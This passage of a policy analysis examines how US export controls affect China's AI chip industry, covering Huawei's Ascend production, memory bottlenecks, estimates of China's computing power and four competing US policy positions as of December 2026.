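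Huawei's recent output has also relied heavily on foreign factories. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei had got around the export controls to stockpile more than 2.9 million processor dies, the bare pieces of silicon inside chips, from TSMC, according to The Decoder. Engineers who took apart an Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, found TSMC dies and South Korean memory. IDC counts such a chip as Chinese, so some of the rise in the Chinese share came from a stock of foreign parts that Huawei cannot easily replace.

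The TSMC dies matter less as SMIC expands. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC's capacity for chips at 7 nanometres and below was 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026. It expected memory to become the tighter limit on AI chip production. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* is less optimistic about SMIC and finds China's access to advanced processor manufacturing, memory and packaging all "severely constrained".

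### Linking many weaker chips

Huawei makes up part of the gap by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks so they can exchange data quickly and work as one machine. Nvidia's equivalent has 72 chips in a single rack. By ChinaTalk's conversion rates, 384 Ascend 910Cs equal about 295 H100s, and 72 B200s equal about 180. Huawei's system has more computing power but uses over five times as many chips.

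Each added chip helps less as the system grows, because chips have to wait for one another's results. Suppose six weak chips match one strong chip on paper. If each weak chip spends a quarter of its time waiting for data, eight are needed to do the same work. In the CloudMatrix, every chip can communicate with every other at full speed. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which Huawei planned to ship in late 2026, connects up to 8,192 chips, too many for every pair to communicate at full speed. Data travelling between distant chips must pass through shared links, which can become congested. Software can keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips, but this works better for some AI models than for others. Huawei has not published the measurements that would show how well the larger system performs.

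Huawei's AI chips use a lot of electricity for the computing power they provide. Its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Horinger's computing capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Huawei would need about 2.4 gigawatts to match Colossus 2 with the same chips.

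National figures show a similar penalty. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* measured Epoch AI's data by electricity use instead and put China's share at about 11%. Chinese companies' chips therefore seem to use more than twice as much power as everyone else's for the same amount of calculation. Huawei's chips explain only part of this gap, because Chinese companies also own many H20s, which Nvidia deliberately slowed.

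### Memory

High-bandwidth memory is a separate chokepoint. To generate each word of an answer, an AI system has to read much of the model from memory, so a fast processor with slow memory spends most of its time waiting for data. Suppose a model takes up 100 gigabytes and the chip reads all of it for each word. The 950PR's memory could supply the data for at most 16 words a second, the 950DT's for 40 and the B300's for 80. When a chip processes many users' requests together, each reading serves all of them, but the chip with more bandwidth keeps its advantage.

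HBM is fast because thousands of tiny wires connect the memory stack to the processor. Stacking the memory chips is difficult, and a fault in one layer can ruin the whole stack. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before Washington restricted HBM in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026.

Huawei's product range reflects the shortage. The 950PR probably uses cheaper, slower memory that China can already make in quantity. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascends for 2026 breaks down as follows.

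| Chip | Memory | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

About a third of these chips depend on foreign memory, and only 16% have Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). With the 950PR, Huawei redesigned a product to avoid a chokepoint, as it had done with its base stations, but the chip is much less useful for generating answers.

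#### CXMT

CXMT, the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM, the memory from which HBM is built, is the Chinese company best placed to end the shortage. Its share of the world's DRAM, measured by storage capacity, rose from 1% in 2021 to 9% in 2025, according to *An analysis of CXMT’s prospects ahead of its IPO* by Morningstar, an investment research firm. Morningstar estimates that CXMT's technology, once six to nine years behind that of the leading companies, is now three or four years behind.

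Morningstar expects CXMT to have capacity for 325,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, about a seventh of the combined capacity of CXMT and the three leaders, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. CXMT's share is lower when measured by how much data the chips can store, at a forecast 10% for 2026, probably because its older technology fits less data on each wafer.

Little of that capacity goes to HBM. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT was producing 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025, and that this will rise to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI uses these estimates. The 2026 figure is about 9% of CXMT's capacity. Morningstar expected CXMT to start selling HBM3 by 2026, but the leading companies have already moved beyond that generation.

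Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese makers. It projects that the ratio will fall to 11 by 2028, which would be rapid progress. But by then Nvidia's chips will do far more computation per gigabyte of memory, so the computing power Huawei could produce with Chinese HBM alone would still be only about 1% of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers supplied that year, it would reach 11%.

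The restriction on foreign HBM gives Chinese chip designers a strong reason to buy from CXMT and help it improve. TechRadar describes this mechanism, and CXMT's planned growth in HBM production is consistent with it. CXMT's growth in ordinary memory has other causes. Morningstar credits heavy investment, government support and a worldwide shortage that began when the leading makers moved production to AI memory. Electronics companies outside China have turned to CXMT because they cannot get enough memory elsewhere. The export controls also hold CXMT back by preventing it from buying EUV machines. Morningstar doubts that CXMT can narrow the gap with the leading makers much further without these machines.

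### Huawei after 2019

Huawei is the usual example of a company that US controls strengthened. In *Backfire*, a study for ITIF, Balbontin (2025) argues that Huawei is more innovative than it was before Washington tried to cut off its supplies.

Huawei depended heavily on American companies, which by 2019 accounted for a third of its spending and 33 of its 92 largest suppliers. The Entity List cut Huawei off from American components and from Google's services for its phones, though temporary licences softened the effect for a little over a year. In August 2020 the US government let those licences lapse and closed off most of Huawei's access to TSMC's advanced chips. Qualcomm and Intel later received licences to sell Huawei a few products, such as 4G phone chips, but the government revoked them in May 2024. Microsoft's licence to supply Windows for Huawei's laptops expired in March 2025.

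Huawei replaced Google's version of Android with its own operating system, HarmonyOS, which launched in 2019 and now has nearly a billion users, according to Balbontin. Balbontin puts Huawei's share of the world telecoms equipment market in 2024 at 34% in the summary and 31% in the introduction, and reports a gain of two percentage points since 2018 in both places.

The only evidence for Huawei's other achievements is the company's own statements. It says that by 2023 it had replaced more than 13,000 components and redesigned over 4,000 circuit boards. In August 2025 it claimed to have built an entire ecosystem independent of US technology. The Ascend 910C casts doubt on that claim because it contains TSMC dies and South Korean memory, both made with American equipment and software. Replacing 13,000 components is also less impressive if the few it has not replaced are the hardest to make.

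Balbontin's own evidence complicates the claim that the controls caused Huawei's recovery. Huawei had expected American action since 2012 and began work on an operating system years before it was put on the Entity List. It had also invested heavily in research, and the Chinese state gave it substantial support after the restrictions. Fear of a ban may therefore explain more of Huawei's success than the ban itself. A company with less warning or less money might not have survived. Albertson and colleagues found that Chinese companies on the Entity List typically lost more than half their revenue compared with similar unlisted ones.

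The study estimates that American companies lost more than $33 billion in sales to Huawei between 2021 and 2024. The policy cost the United States those sales, but the total does not show how much of the business went to Chinese suppliers. Balbontin says some of the lost business strengthened companies in other countries, including Japan.

### China's total computing power

ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, added up four sources to estimate that Chinese developers had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2025.

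| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

ChinaTalk's companion demand-side analysis estimated how much computing power China would need to develop and run its AI models, and reached nearly the same total. The two authors worked independently, which makes the estimate more credible, but each had to guess at several large quantities, so they could have agreed partly by luck.

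The Ascend 910C accounts for more than half of the computing power in the Chinese-made category. Engineers who took apart one 910C found TSMC dies and Korean memory. If most 910Cs contain the same parts, China's own supply chain provided well under a third of the total.

Huawei's expected 2026 output would nearly double the computing power from Chinese-made chips. If Nvidia's 250,000 H200s reached Chinese customers, they would add about 250,000 H100-equivalents, equal to more than half of all the legal imports in the table.

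#### Legal imports

The H20 accounts for almost half of the computing power from legal imports. About 1.5 million H20s provide as much as some 224,000 H100s. This comparison understates the H20's value, because the chip has slow processors but fast memory. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at generating answers.

#### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is higher than ChinaTalk's estimate and would be about a third of the computing power inside China. Using Epoch AI's figure instead would bring the total available to Chinese developers to about 3 million H100-equivalents and raise the foreign share from 68% to 70%.

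Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It first added up allegations of chips going missing or leaving legitimate supply chains, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up to about 530,000, assuming that investigators had probably detected only about a quarter of the smuggling. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by their likely sales, which gave about 700,000. Its final figure combines the two estimates.

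The detection rate is the weakest part of the calculation, since it could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. Trade records offer some independent support. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggled chips reduce the controls' harm to Chinese developers, but they also take sales from Chinese chipmakers.

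#### Rented chips

Chinese companies can also use Nvidia's best chips without importing them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that in December 2025 Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for access to 15,000 B200s, equivalent to about 37,500 H100s. Such deals were lawful when Carnegie described them, before the November 2026 US rule on remote access.

ChinaTalk doubted that developers could train large models on these chips, because of delays in sending data over long distances. But Alibaba and ByteDance have been doing so in Southeast Asia, according to Carnegie and TechSpot.

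#### China's share of the world total

Published estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power range from 5% to 14%, mainly because they count different chips. ChinaTalk uses a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents. Legal imports and Huawei's chips make up about 6% of that total, close to Epoch AI's 5% estimate for ownership, which excludes smuggled chips. Adding smuggled chips and those from other Chinese makers brings the share to 9%, near the 10% that Epoch AI derives from customs and production data since 2022. Including rented chips raises it to 14%.

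Colossus 2 alone has more computing power than all the Chinese-made chips in ChinaTalk's estimate. If Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents are 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, the site has about 1.2 million. The comparison slightly favours the American site because its figure is from November 2026.

### Why good Chinese models do not prove independence

China is much closer to the US in AI models than in chips. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. It was the best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run. The comparison could not include unreleased models.

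A three-month gap shows that the controls have not kept Chinese companies from building strong models, but it is weak evidence on whether they could do so without foreign chips, because developers can train on imported, smuggled or rented Nvidia hardware. Only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips, according to WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*. WireScreen sells supply-chain data and does not explain there how it chose the 22, but Li also finds that Nvidia still dominates the training of the most advanced models.

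Software is one reason. Epoch AI argues that programs for Chinese chips are often unstable and poorly documented, so developers will probably keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete the training, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia.

The controls could eventually help Huawei. Developers who cannot get Nvidia chips have to use Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei can use the faults they find to improve its software and design better chips. Nvidia built much of its advantage by working with leading AI companies in this way. Epoch AI thinks the process has begun in China but is at an early stage.

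One sign of progress is a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether the claim is technically plausible. If it is true, Chinese chips are good enough for some very large training runs. Whether China could replace those chips without foreign memory, machines or spare parts would still depend on its factories.

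## What policy analysts and lawmakers conclude

American analysts mostly accept that export controls have slowed China and that Chinese companies are replacing foreign suppliers. But they recommend opposite policies because they disagree about which effect matters more and how soon. Four policies have serious support, and each depends on an assumption that the evidence has not settled.

| Policy | Premise | What would count against it |
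|---|---|---|
| Sell China more chips | Chinese companies will stay with American products if they can buy them | Purchases of Chinese chips keep growing while American ones are freely available |
| Keep narrow controls and spend more on American research | Controls only buy time, so a lasting lead has to come from innovation | A short delay proves decisive |
| Tighten controls on tools, parts and servicing | Chinese suppliers lack skill and components more than customers, and allies will cooperate | Chinese toolmakers advance fastest where foreign supply has stopped |
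| Restrict computing power above all | The next few years of AI could settle who leads for a long time | Chinese AI companies keep up with far less computing power |

### The law in early December 2026

Since January 2026 the US government has considered applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. It has approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but they pass through the United States so that the government can collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The permission does not cover Blackwell, the generation after the H200. The permission was still in force in early December, although Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 to China.

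The rule of 16 November restricts the other lawful route to Nvidia's chips, which was to rent them abroad. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A data centre now needs a licence if it uses advanced American chips to provide "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. Sending such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand also requires a licence, though qualifying American-owned buyers are exempt. The rule also makes it harder for foreign factories to accept orders from chip designers that Washington has not approved.

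The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) says the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. Unusually, the bureau credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. While the administration prepared to tighten this control, it was loosening another. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had been pressing staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

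Congress was considering three further measures as additions to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes them as follows:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for AI chips that leave the United States.
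- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines, and give allies 150 days to align their own controls.

None of the three was law on 5 December. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to add them to the defence bill, and Faisal reports that his was the last approval the negotiators needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. 葉 (2026) reports in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* that it aimed to vote on this one before the year-end recess.

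### Selling chips to keep China dependent

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is the best-known advocate of selling chips to China. In April 2026 he said that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News. Each Nvidia sale takes revenue from Huawei and helps pay for Nvidia's next chip. Chinese developers who work on Nvidia hardware also find faults in Nvidia's software, when they might otherwise be helping Huawei fix its own. And Washington can threaten to cut off Chinese customers only if American companies are selling to them.

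The argument assumes that Chinese companies would choose Nvidia chips and that their government would let them. Washington's decision to allow H200 sales to China partly tested that assumption.

In July, six months after the policy changed, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of the chip to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Beijing then began to approve imports case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that American licences allowed each buyer up to about 100,000 chips but required most of them to stay outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

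Nvidia's licensed chip sales to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume.

Beijing clearly discouraged the imports, but the size of the backlog is uncertain. Reuters reported, in an article republished by AsiaOne, that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's approval. If Nvidia's $2.4 billion had paid for all of them, each would have cost $4,000, a tenth of the price Epoch AI assumed for a B300. Many of the chips may therefore have been unsold stock, or the count may be too high.

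There is no sign that H200 sales slowed Chinese purchases of local chips, but hardly any H200s had arrived by mid-2026, so the test was too small to show much. Huawei's shipments were still rising in the first half of 2026, though growth had slowed since late 2025. Some buyers may have held back orders in the hope of getting H200s, but Huawei's limited supply of chips and memory explains the slowdown at least as well. IDC's figures stop in June, before the first sizeable H200 deliveries.

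More H200 imports might not have reduced Huawei's sales much. Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand, so an imported chip mostly fills an order that Huawei would have had to turn away or delay. Imports would take more business from Huawei once its production caught up with demand. This weakens both the claim that H200 sales are holding Chinese chipmakers back now and the claim that a ban is giving them a large immediate boost.

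Emily Harding of CSIS criticised the case for selling US chips to China in a November interview with Bloomberg. According to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026), she said some policymakers felt misled by the argument that sales would hold back China's industry. In her view, Chinese firms have obtained leading technology, which they both use and copy. The evidence supports her point about use, since foreign chips supplied most of the computing power available to Chinese developers at the end of 2025. Her point about copying is weaker. Although a finished chip can reveal parts of its design, Huawei's main difficulty is manufacturing, and SMIC can't learn how to manufacture an H200 from the finished chip.

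The sellers can reply that Beijing blocked the sales before they could have any effect. They can also point to smuggling, which Huang acknowledged when senators questioned him on 3 December, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). Chinese buyers who pay smugglers for Nvidia's chips evidently still want them. Some Chinese commentators also expect supply to affect which chips buyers choose. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua says a long halt in H200 shipments could speed up the move to local chips (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). Ma was speaking to Global Times, a state newspaper that often presents American controls as self-defeating, but his reasoning is sound.

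The sellers are probably right that Chinese companies would buy more Nvidia chips if they could, but too optimistic about Beijing, which has decided to limit the companies' dependence on those chips and has the power to do so.

Dependence is also difficult to use as leverage because a threat to stop sales is useful only if Chinese buyers believe it, and buyers who believe it have a reason to find another supplier. Washington could get the most from its leverage by almost never using it, but its reversals over the H20 in 2025 and the H200 in 2026 have made that harder.

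### Narrow controls and more American research

In the CSIS report *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) argues that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership. He recommends combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation. Wessner and two other CSIS analysts also argued in 2026 that the chip controls had aligned Chinese buyers with Chinese suppliers. Their evidence that toolmakers were gaining ground while advanced production remained difficult fits his conclusion that the controls delay China but also make it a stronger competitor.

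A hypothetical example shows why he puts so much weight on research. In it, the United States is five years ahead and China closes the gap by three months every year.

| | Lead now | China's gain each year | Years until China catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 5 years | 3 months | 20 |
| Controls delay China by a year | 6 years | 3 months | 24 |
| Same delay, but China then gains faster | 6 years | 3.6 months | 20 |
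| No controls, faster American research | 5 years | 1.5 months | 40 |

In this example, the controls add a fixed amount to the US lead, which a modest increase in China's pace would cancel. Faster American research reduces how much China catches up every year. But the example optimistically assumes that more research spending would halve China's annual gain. It also treats every year of the lead as equally valuable. Anyone who thinks the next three years of AI matter more than the following twenty would value the delay from the controls much more highly.

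Few supporters of tighter controls oppose research spending, so Wessner disagrees with them mainly about how much to restrict. By his reasoning, a "targeted" control should cause enough delay to justify the sales American companies lose and the business Chinese suppliers gain.

ITIF reaches a similar view of export controls from a more confrontational starting point, treating them as one tool among many. In *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 2*, Atkinson, Balbontin and colleagues (2026) make more than 100 recommendations for slowing China's advanced industries. They doubt that American research and industrial policy can keep up with Chinese spending, so they would not rely on Wessner's remedy alone. They also want to limit Chinese companies' access to American university research, finance and customers, and to help American firms compete with them in other countries.

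ITIF argues against relying on export controls largely by contrasting China with the Soviet Union. It makes the familiar points that China has a larger market and is better at finding substitutes. It adds that CoCom, which had 17 members at its height, was better organised than today's informal arrangements, and that Soviet companies were never likely to take world markets from American ones, whereas Chinese companies already do.

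Atkinson and colleagues therefore want American firms to move production out of China but keep selling there. They argue that every yuan an American firm earns in China is one that a Chinese rival does not earn. Their main example is Huawei's recovery. They think Washington could have crippled the company in the late 2000s or early 2010s, but was too late by the late 2010s. Huawei prepared early and had state support, so its survival is better evidence that controls can fail than that controls made the company stronger.

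ITIF proposes that the Commerce Department impose new controls only if it is certain that China cannot get similar technology at home or from another country. Controls on EUV machines would meet this test, but controls on many of the products in the US-China Business Council's survey would not if the companies' answers were accurate.

The test has two weaknesses. It covers only what China can buy when Washington writes the rule, but the substitution argument is about suppliers that appear afterwards. It also requires certainty, a standard so high that a single promising Chinese prototype could end a control years before anyone could produce the machine in quantity.

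The point about yuan also leaves out the effect on the buyer. Selling an H200 to Alibaba takes a customer from Huawei but improves Alibaba's AI. ITIF names both semiconductors and AI as industries that underpin national power, so it is unclear whether the sale would serve its goal of weakening Chinese industry.

### Tighter controls on tools, parts and servicing

Supporters of the MATCH Act want to limit what Chinese factories can make. Senator Pete Ricketts, who is leading the effort, says keeping advanced equipment out of China is necessary to stop it from building its own chip industry, 葉 reports. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* that three conservative groups (American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action) urged House leaders in August to pass all three bills.

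The best argument for stricter rules is that Beijing already wants independence as much as it can, so they would add little motivation but remove a lot of foreign help. Unlike a sales ban, a servicing rule would also affect machines that China already owns, including the ASML machines used to make its 7-nanometre chips.

The House Rules Committee (2026) published an amendment in June that takes this approach. It would require the US government to ask allied governments to control exports of "key chokepoint" equipment to all of China, to presume denial for exports to China's most important chip factories, and to require licences for servicing equipment there. Countrywide controls are simpler to enforce than rules that depend on what a factory makes, because a factory can buy a machine for older chips and then use it for newer ones. Faisal reports that lawmakers softened the servicing provision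 from a ban to a licence requirement during negotiations over the defence bill. How much the provision would hurt Chinese factories therefore depends on how many licences Washington grants.

The plan depends on the allies, whose position Atkinson and colleagues describe as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each does better by defecting. If Washington stops its own toolmakers from selling, a Dutch or Japanese company can take the orders. European and Japanese equipment exports to China rose sharply after the American controls, which is consistent with this account. ITIF proposes a new version of CoCom. The MATCH Act sets a deadline, with penalties for foreign companies if their governments do not follow.

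European governments have objected strongly. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should settle export controls by consultation, and the Dutch government called the bill an unacceptable extension of American jurisdiction. China accounts for about 20% of ASML's sales. According to 葉, JPMorgan estimates that the controls would reduce ASML's expected 2028 revenue by 10%. Allies might comply for fear of penalties but redesign their products to avoid American parts, which would weaken the next set of controls.

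The premise that Chinese suppliers mainly lack skill and components is more convincing for lithography than for cleaning or etching machines. A servicing ban could also create the demand that Chinese parts makers have lacked, as happened on a small scale with Naura's replacement chucks for Lam's machines. By its supporters' standards, the MATCH Act would therefore work best if it focused on machines and parts that no Chinese company is close to making.

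### Computing power first

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, traces much of the dispute to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to help build the next generation of AI. AI developers already do this to some extent. Models cannot yet build their successors without human help, but that point may be getting closer. Rhodium's analysts think the basic question is whether reaching it would give the leader a decisive advantage or have effects that spread out over time.

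Anthropic and many others who want strict controls expect AI self-improvement to bring a decisive advantage. They think the United States should use its lead in computing power while it has one, even if China has a stronger chip industry in the 2030s as a result. Anthropic also wants limits on how fast American companies develop the most powerful AI, but thinks the country can accept them only if China slows down too. Huang and others who want to sell chips to China regard self-improvement as another step in AI's ordinary progress, so they give more weight to later years, when China could have its own supply of chips.

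Rhodium compared two policies by estimating how much more computing power would be installed in the United States than would be available to Chinese companies in total. In the transactional scenario, Washington lets Chinese companies rent American computing power, but only through the large American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, it enforces limits on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

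| US computing power as a multiple of China's | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict enforcement gives the United States a larger lead in every column. Enforcement adds most to that lead if Chinese chipmakers do badly, because Chinese developers then have few domestic chips to replace the foreign ones they lose.

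Rhodium's estimates also allow a rough test of the claim that strict controls backfire. If strict enforcement made rapid Chinese growth certain and a transactional policy would have kept growth slow, strict enforcement would still have given a larger American lead in 2027, and the lead in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy. On these estimates, even an extreme backfire would only cancel the benefit of strict enforcement by 2030.

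The sellers' case would have to depend on later effects. With strict enforcement, China would own most of its computing power and know how to produce more. Under the transactional policy, China would rent much of it, and Washington could still cut off access. That difference could matter a great deal in 2035, but it may hardly matter to someone who expects the race to be over by 2029.

Rhodium's table also supports the case for tighter tool controls. Under strict enforcement, the United States would be 17 times ahead in 2030 if Chinese growth is slow, but only five times ahead if it is fast. Tool controls would do as much for the US lead as all the restrictions on chips and remote access if they could keep China on the slower path, but they would be a serious mistake if they pushed it onto the faster one.

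Rhodium thinks a middle path is the most likely outcome. Fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives in the White House would keep the government from committing to either policy, while Beijing would continue to pursue self-reliance. This is arguably the worst of the three outcomes for Washington, since half-enforced controls give Chinese companies a reason to switch suppliers and leave them enough foreign computing power to keep up while they switch. Rhodium argues that Washington would have to close the routes for smuggling and unregulated rental before pursuing either of the clearer policies. The November rule fits either one, because the government can grant or refuse the licences it requires.

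The evidence on whether computing power is decisive is mixed. In December 2026, China's best open model was only about three months behind the best public American models, even though the US had about six times as much computing power on Rhodium's figures. That suggests computing power matters less than its advocates think, at least for public models. But the rental rule had been in force for barely two weeks. Tao cites a CNBC report that tighter access to Nvidia's chips and limits on copying the outputs of American models could widen the gap through 2027. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms expert, told Tao that the gap could persist for "quite some time", though he expected China to do well at making AI cheap and widely available.

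### What the STAR Market figures would support

Taken at face value, Morgan Stanley's figures support the sellers' argument most. If the controls doubled the share of newly listed companies that work on chokepoints, then Washington is helping to create competitors to American firms, and Huang's warning about self-reliance looks right. Wessner could cite the same rise as a sign that the controls won't delay China much longer and that American research needs more money.

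A supporter of the MATCH Act could conclude the opposite, that a surge of new Chinese toolmakers is a reason to restrict parts quickly, because companies that still buy foreign pumps and power supplies are easier to stop before they find local ones. Those who care most about China's computing power could mostly ignore the figures, because a company that goes public in 2026 to pay for a new factory will add little to that power before 2028.

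The figures are consistent with all four positions because they don't measure what the positions disagree about: whether Alibaba would buy from Nvidia if Beijing allowed it, whether a new toolmaker could survive without foreign parts, whether the Netherlands would follow Washington, and how much a two-year lead in AI is worth. Even a perfect count of chokepoint companies, undistorted by listing rules, would not answer these questions.
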